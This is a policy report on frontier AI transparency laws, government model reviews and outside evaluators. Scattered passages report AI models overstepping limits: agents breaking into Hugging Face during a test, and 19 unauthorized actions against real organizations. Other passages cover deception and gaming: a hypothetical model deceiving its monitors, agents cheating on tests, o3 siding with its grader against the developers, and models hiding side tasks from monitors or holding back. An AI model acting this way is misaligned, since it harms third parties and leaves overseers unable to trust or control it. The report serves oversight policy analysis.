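SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not require labs to disclose anything about biased answers or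 lost jobs.

### What a lab must publish, and what it tells only the state

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside evaluators, how it stops people from stealing unreleased models, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

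The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. A lab could therefore comply by making modest promises and keeping them. It could also weaken a promise that had become inconvenient, as long as it explained the change.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must include the basic facts and summarize the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement, so a lab that already publishes detailed cards may have little to add.

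Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries, the incident reports, or reports from employees, whom the disclosure law protects if they raise certain concerns.

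SB 53 lets a lab redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The lab must keep the full text for five years and, where it can do so safely, describe what kind of material it removed and why. This is generous to the labs, since they choose the cuts themselves and the law provides for no routine check. But an investigator who suspects that a lab has hidden something embarrassing can at least ask for the full text.

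A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads people about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### One model from internal use to release

Suppose a large lab starts training a model called Heron in January. The table shows what the lab would have to disclose under SB 53.

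| Stage | What the state gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| January: training starts | Nothing about Heron | The lab's general safety framework |
| February: staff begin using Heron to write software | A summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, normally within three months | Nothing |
| April: Heron deceives the staff who monitor it | An incident report within 15 days, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Nothing at the time |
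| May: outside evaluators test Heron | Nothing new | Nothing |
| July: customers get Heron | The published transparency report | The published transparency report |
| If the lab never releases Heron | More summaries, if it makes more assessments | Nothing |

The outside tests in May don't require the lab to publish a report, because the law doesn't count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. Giving Heron to a few partners to use in their own work would count, even if nobody else could buy it.

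The law also sets no date by which the lab must assess the risks of using Heron internally. The lab's framework must explain how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, but the lab decides what that review involves. The lab sends the state a summary of "any assessment", so it sends nothing if it hasn't made one.

Anthropic's recent models show that the confidential channel is more useful for models a company doesn't release. Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its system card came out, so a quarterly summary could easily have reached the state after the public had read the card. But SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the public anything about Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release.

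Charnock and colleagues proposed giving the public high-level summaries and regulators the sensitive detail. For internal use, California requires the detail for regulators but not the summaries for the public. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymized, combined information on critical safety incidents. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may find it hard to give useful details without revealing which lab they came from.

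Some critics doubt that anyone will use all these documents. Most people would struggle to understand a risk assessment, and even experts have trouble comparing system cards. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes a purpose for disclosure that doesn't require many readers. On this account, lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and government bodies check their claims, which gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later. The checking is the weaker part because SB 53 itself gives the state no right to inspect a lab.

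### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. Amendments signed on March 27, 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

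The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is somewhat stricter than SB 53. A lab must describe its procedures "in detail". It must report on internal use at least every three months unless the state agrees to less frequent reports, and it must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. It must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name its main owners and help pay the office's costs. The department can write further rules, which may be the most important difference, because New York may be able to ask for more without passing another law if frameworks are too vague.

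Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first American law to require audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, which addresses the main weakness in California's treatment of trade secrets. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

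The auditor's main job is to judge whether the lab complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, so a lab could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law demands.

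California and New York both considered similar duties and dropped them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarizes an earlier draft of California's bill that would have required yearly audits from 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law became weaker after the tech industry lobbied against it. New York removed a requirement for outside evaluation after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

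The EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. As CSIS notes, the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights as risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way for companies to comply. Most of the leading labs signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

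Europeans don't necessarily learn more, though. Under the Code, a lab sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The lab publishes summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The only substantial document the public is certain to get is the summary of training data that the Act itself requires.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
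|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | AI Office, plus a public summary of training data |
| Risks from internal use | State, every three months or as the lab chooses | State, every three months or as agreed | State, every three months or as agreed | No separate regular report |
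| Serious incidents | State, within 15 days | State, within 72 hours | State, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, published with redactions | No, but the Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

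All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that put someone in imminent danger.

### What happened in 2026

The labs already published most of the documents that SB 53 requires, so it is hard to tell how much the law added. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports, for example, give far more detail than the statute requires. The law did change the legal status of some promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to satisfy SB 53, and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. By dividing its promises this way, a company can try to limit which ones a court could enforce.

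The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers or works against them, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

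OpenAI replied that a high cybersecurity rating triggered those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. The company conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 gives a lab a defense for a false statement if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it provides no such defense for breaking a framework. An honest mistake would therefore not protect OpenAI, which would have to show that its reading of the framework was correct. In the long run, though, cases like this give labs a reason to make their frameworks harder to break by adding exceptions and avoiding firm commitments, which would make the frameworks less informative to the public.

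Outsiders knew there was something to dispute only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its assessment of the model. The Midas Project could not bring a case itself, because only the attorney general can.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake.

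The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it is aimed at the developer's own controls, shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI system could break into another company and cause a few million dollars of damage without meeting any of these conditions. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

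California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Eleven months is a short time for an investigation and a court case, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence that the labs complied. Without an audit or an inspection, the attorney general would mostly have to rely on published documents, employees and the press to discover a breach.

Even a successful case might not cost a large lab much. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum for the larger company would be $600 million. If a lab cared only about the fine, it would keep something secret whenever:

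value of secrecy > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

A lab facing an even chance of a $1 million penalty would profit from keeping any secret worth more than $500,000. The law deters more than this calculation suggests, because a lab can commit several violations at once and may lose customers, staff or investors if a court finds that it misled people about safety. But those losses depend on publicity and are smallest for the confidential reports, which outsiders never expect to see.

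### Training data and compelled speech

A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, also took effect on January 1, 2026. According to CalMatters, it requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system they have made available to Californians since the start of 2022. The documentation must summarize the datasets at a high level, including their sources, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no revenue threshold, so the objection about small firms is stronger here.

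In their first filings, OpenAI and Anthropic described in general terms the kinds of data they used, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users, but did not list individual datasets. A novelist could not tell from these filings whether either company had trained on her books. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary and sets no penalty of its own, so companies have little reason to be more specific.

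xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, and that California was in effect taking its property without paying for it. It also argued that the law was too vague, and that it violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. That was a preliminary decision, and a company that could point to a particular dataset and show what rivals would gain from knowing about it might do better.

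The argument about compelled speech could matter to SB 53 as well. American courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell, as on a food label. They are more skeptical of laws that make companies give opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the requirement forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.

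Much of SB 53 falls between these examples. A model's release date is a fact, but a lab's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon involves judgment, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Still, the state doesn't tell the lab what to conclude or which risks to call unacceptable, and reports about a product's physical dangers are more like ordinary safety information than a hate speech policy is. Confidential reports to a regulator also seem easier to defend than compelled public statements, though they do less for the public.

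### Federal attempts to override the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws on frontier AI. In 2025 it considered banning state AI laws for ten years but dropped the idea. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". The order also asked officials to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosure.

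In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules override some conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, believes neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. The courts have not settled the question. Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by xAI and the Justice Department.

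Congress could override the states, and recent bills would do so to different degrees. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's training-data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft also included federal rules on transparency, incident reports and independent verification, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter".

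The same two sponsors then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would prevent states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. On November 19 Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that a state law would remain in force if it protected people better than the federal one. That version has better prospects once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but someone would still have to decide which of two laws is more protective. Illinois, for example, requires audits but doesn't require safety frameworks until 2028.

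The California, New York and Illinois laws share the same thresholds and most of the same wording. Supporters of a single national law argue that companies can't cope with a patchwork of state rules, which is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general but a weak one about these three. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on complying with them, expects labs that are ready for California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois before the audits begin. California and New York may also accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule, and Illinois has a similar but broader provision. State legislators told Dougherty (2026) that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so their laws already work somewhat like a national standard.

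### Whether transparency is enough

Anthropic backed all three laws, but in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that they are no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he feared that detailed rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He thinks Mythos Preview has shown that the cybersecurity risks are real, and that risks from biological weapons may soon follow. In his view, detailed rules now have a clear target, and the political response is already at least a year behind.

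Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. He would require tests of every model above a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release. A public agency could run the tests, or private organizations that the government licenses and inspects could do so. He would also require strong security standards to prevent the theft of models, tested by regular break-in attempts, and prompt reports of incidents in the four areas the tests cover, from cybersecurity to automated AI research. To prevent abuse, the government could act only on those four risks and would need safeguards against political favoritism. He says more aggressive measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

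This would fill two gaps in SB 53. A regulator could act on what it learned, whereas California can at most fine a lab for misreporting a danger or breaking its own rules. Incident reports could also cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, if the new law set lower thresholds for harm than California's.

Critics had accused Anthropic of self-interest well before the essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the company was using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation and said the aim was to use regulation to eliminate open models, which anyone can download.

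This argument has some merit. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a legal requirement would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that does little testing. Testing also has fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one. Makers of open models have a further problem that Anthropic doesn't, because they can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

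But the proposal would also expose Anthropic to serious losses, because the company sells some of the most capable models in the world, and a regulator would be most likely to stop those. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the federal government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, so the danger to Anthropic's business was real. A threshold based on computing power would also exempt most small firms, at least until models above the threshold become cheap to train.

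People with no stake in a lab have also concluded that the current laws are insufficient. On September 3, 2026, five of the legislators behind the three state disclosure laws, including Wiener, responded to reports that AI agents had cheated on tests and hacked companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) call on the labs to agree immediately on a pace of development that outsiders can verify, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. They propose this in addition to government regulation, and they made the request before two of the three laws had taken effect.

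Congress has begun to consider letting the government stop a model, though under a narrower power than Amodei wants. The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million each per day. Because the risk must be imminent, the secretary would need to learn of it in time. If only the lab's staff use the model, that depends on what the lab reports or what an inspector finds.

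## Government reviews that the public cannot see

Federal officials have tested some frontier models before release since 2024. In 2026 they signed up more labs and made one company suspend two of its models. They also agreed with the industry on a framework for reviewing new models, but the White House has not published it.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, runs the tests. PYMNTS's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Agree to US Government Oversight of New AI Models* (2026) reports that by early May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not yet seen. It had reviewed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on May 5 it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give it early access to their models. The public learns little from these arrangements. The Congressional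 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Meanwhile the White House had begun to intervene over individual models. It asked Anthropic not to offer Mythos to more customers, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the model would be misused and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. They had no specific legal authority to block the model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, but it was already in a dispute with the Defense Department and had reason to avoid making it worse.

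On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a more formal process. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

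A developer can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

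Thirty days before release is fairly late for a review to start. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. If the process had already existed and Anthropic had given the model to its partners that day, the government could have started work on March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. A model that a lab never plans to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, has no release date to count back from, so the government might never see it through this process.

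### The order to suspend Fable and Mythos

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they worked in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The fullest official account of the order is in a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration on August 3 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

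The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose it. The senators wrote in their letter that it was later described as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, but did not say who described it that way. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. After two weeks of private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted all the restrictions on June 30. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models on June 26. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it would offer them first to a few organizations that the government had vetted.

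The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the department for suspending whole models without naming a specific prohibited use, and calls for public criteria. Without such criteria, outsiders can't judge whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify an 18-day shutdown.

The episode also makes it harder to call the review process voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, both describe it as licensing in practice. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that the June 2 order cites no statute that would allow compulsory licensing, and expects courts to quickly block any attempt at it.

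These views are compatible. A lab could probably defeat a licensing rule in court, but a lab that refuses a review could still face export controls, and its customers might lose access to the model while the lab contests the controls.

### What people know about the August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary framework for testing AI was final. It did not release the document, the measures it would use in testing or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the framework.

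Most of the details come from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources and other press reports. The table compares these details with the June order.

| Question | June order | Press reports | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks | The threshold, and what "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
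| Who is in charge? | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from across the administration run the review | Who decides what to do about a serious problem |
| When does the government get a model? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | When it is nearly ready to launch | Whether officials can ask for more time |
| What are the tests? | A classified benchmark of cyber abilities | No details of the tests themselves | The tests, the standard for passing and the results |
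| Who are the trusted partners? | Organizations that the developer and government choose together | No list | Their names, and how others could join them |

A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's definition, though it might meet the reported definition, depending on what "national security risk" means.

According to the sources, labs would also keep a model under review in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail, and limit their own employees' access. If this is right, the review would interrupt internal use as well as delay release. A lab whose engineers write code with the model would then have a reason to submit it as late as possible.

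Secrecy about the partners matters because early access is valuable. A bank that can use a new model to search its own software for flaws has a head start on criminals and on banks that must wait. The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help, including access to covered models where appropriate. Outsiders can't check whether any of them have received this help.

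### The objections

The five senators accept that some restrictions may be necessary, but argue that unpredictable ones could push customers toward Chinese models. A company won't want to build its products on an American model that might become unavailable without warning. The senators note that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order. That is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but the worry about customers is plausible without it.

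They asked nine questions, including which officials make these decisions, what legal powers they rely on, and how a company can appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Smaller labs have a different complaint. According to one of Nolan's sources, officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies, so the largest labs know what the government wants while their competitors have to guess. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could spare their makers some trouble, but it could also lead customers to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

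Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Their makers can't take them back after release, so checking them beforehand matters more than it does for closed models. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their makers have little reason to volunteer for an American security review.

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9, asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They argued that the process gives the government priority access to powerful technology and lets it restrict everyone else's access. They added that Congress needs to see the framework because it is working on laws about the same subject. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold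 some parts.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and does not appear to have been published since. Conner also asks whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The case for confidential review

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A full report of the software flaws that a model like Mythos Preview found in testing could help attackers until software makers fixed those flaws. Coordinating the repairs takes time, and the June order creates a clearinghouse to do it. The tests may also draw on classified knowledge of how foreign governments attack American networks. And if officials published the test questions, models could learn the answers in training.

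Companies also share more when they can do so in confidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that a review could involve questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety tests. Labs publish little about these subjects. The June order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. The center has evaluated unreleased models that outsiders could not have tested, which suggests that such promises work. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the administration has since planned a broader partnership in which labs and security agencies would share intelligence about threats and test models together.

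Confidential government reviews also carry a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be an attractive target for hackers. A single breach of those systems might expose secrets from several companies, rather than from just one lab.

These arguments support withholding test questions, unfixed flaws and trade secrets. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the rules, such as how a company can appeal or how officials choose trusted partners, because an attacker would gain little from knowing them.

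The threshold for review is harder to make public, because a precise one might reveal which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer might train a model to score just below it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or abilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that officials can also review a model that the screen doesn't flag but that worries them for other reasons.

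### Reviewers who publish part of what they find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with the labs' cooperation and publishes some of its results. In spring 2026 it released further details of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, a staff member publicly clarified that these tests did not cover GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for people who defend critical computer systems. The institute has also published embarrassing information, including a count of 19 unauthorized actions that models took against real people and organizations during its own tests in July.

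METR, which reviewed the cuts in Anthropic's pilot risk report, tells the public whether to trust a company's account of evidence people can't see. The British institute, by contrast, shows the public some of the evidence.

Neither publishes everything, and both depend on labs for access, which may make them cautious about what they release. But their work shows that a reviewer can keep secrets and still tell the public something useful. The American government could publish the number of models it reviewed, the kinds of risk it tested for and how often it asked for changes, without describing any software flaws. California also keeps labs' summaries of internal-use risks confidential, but anyone can read in the law what labs must send.

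### A published accord and Clayton's task force

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the voluntary accord on self-regulation. Trump posted the full text online, so the public can read what the companies promised the government, but it cannot see how the government reviews their models.

The accord asks for four layers of control over frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It asks companies to monitor their models in training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for fixing problems. The auditor reports to that committee, so the findings can stay inside the company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

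Days later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. The group must report on AI's risks and opportunities and decide what the federal government should be responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

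The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The third subject could cover how the government reviews models.

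Putting an intelligence chief in charge is unlikely to reassure people who want more openness. Representative Lori Trahan had argued in August that a civilian agency should oversee AI, so that people could see and question the agency's work. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has since proposed that labs tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. Officials would know more under that plan, but the public would benefit only if officials shared some of the information.

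### What other official documents can show

Without the framework, outsiders have to piece the process together from other documents. The June order is the most useful, because it shows which officials have authority, what deadlines they had and what they may not do. Readers can also check press reports against it. For example, the reported 30-day review matches the order, but the reported exemption for open-weight models does not appear there and depends entirely on unnamed sources.

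The Congressional Research Service report is useful because it identifies gaps, including the lack of a definition of a covered model and of new money for the work. The letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand gives dates for the negotiations over Fable and Mythos. Its signers are political opponents of the administration, so their dates are more reliable than their judgment of how well officials behaved.

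These documents can't show how officials use their power. Outsiders don't know how many models the government has reviewed since August, or whether it treats labs with similar models alike. The senators asked how the administration documents changes that it informally asks a company to make, especially when the company fears export controls if it refuses. If an official makes such a request by phone, there may be no record for a court, a journalist or a later Congress to find.

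## Inspection by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have tested frontier models with the companies' help since at least March 2023, when METR examined GPT-4 and an early Claude, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Some have since read internal documents, questioned staff and worked inside a lab. Unlike the American government, they usually publish at least their conclusions. But no American law yet requires labs to give them access (Illinois's audits start in 2028), so an inspection covers only what the company has agreed to show.

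### What a company can let an evaluator see

Anyone can test a released model, but only with its safeguards on and often with a limit on the number of prompts. A company can give an evaluator much more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time.

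Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model and fine-tune it (train it further).

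The information given to outside evaluators can include the training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Their time for testing can range from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

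Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, which suits a model much more capable than the last one. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which suits a dramatic jump in ability or a release that depends on the evaluator's results. They believe the levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't define them concretely.

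A safety claim from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates the difference. Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly that they could not do serious harm without someone noticing. The last row of the table goes beyond the three levels.

| Access | What the evaluator has | What the evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The released model, with safeguards | Whether the customers' version can hide a side task from a monitor, but nothing about an unreleased model such as Model 2 |
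| AL1 | Prompts and replies before release | Whether the model can complete secret tasks when asked, but probably not whether it is holding back |
| AL2 | Some internal workings, the company's test results and details of its safeguards | Whether the company's own tests were hard enough to support the claim |
| AL3 | The whole model and comprehensive information | Whether further training brings out abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
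| Work inside the company | Staff, monitoring records and internal documents as well | Whether a model has already hidden something from staff, and whether the monitors cover all the places where staff use it |

Evaluators need time because bad behavior may be rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, at random. The chance that an evaluator sees no deception in *n* tasks is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 tasks and 5% for 3,000. An evaluator with a few days and a cap on prompts could miss the deception and truthfully report finding none.

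Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a news digest, describes an experiment in which Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developers' wishes 40% of the time, and a late version 87% of the time. An evaluator with only the late version would have seen the problem but not that it had grown during training. Apollo therefore wants access to intermediate versions, the training data, and records of how the company responded to warning signs.

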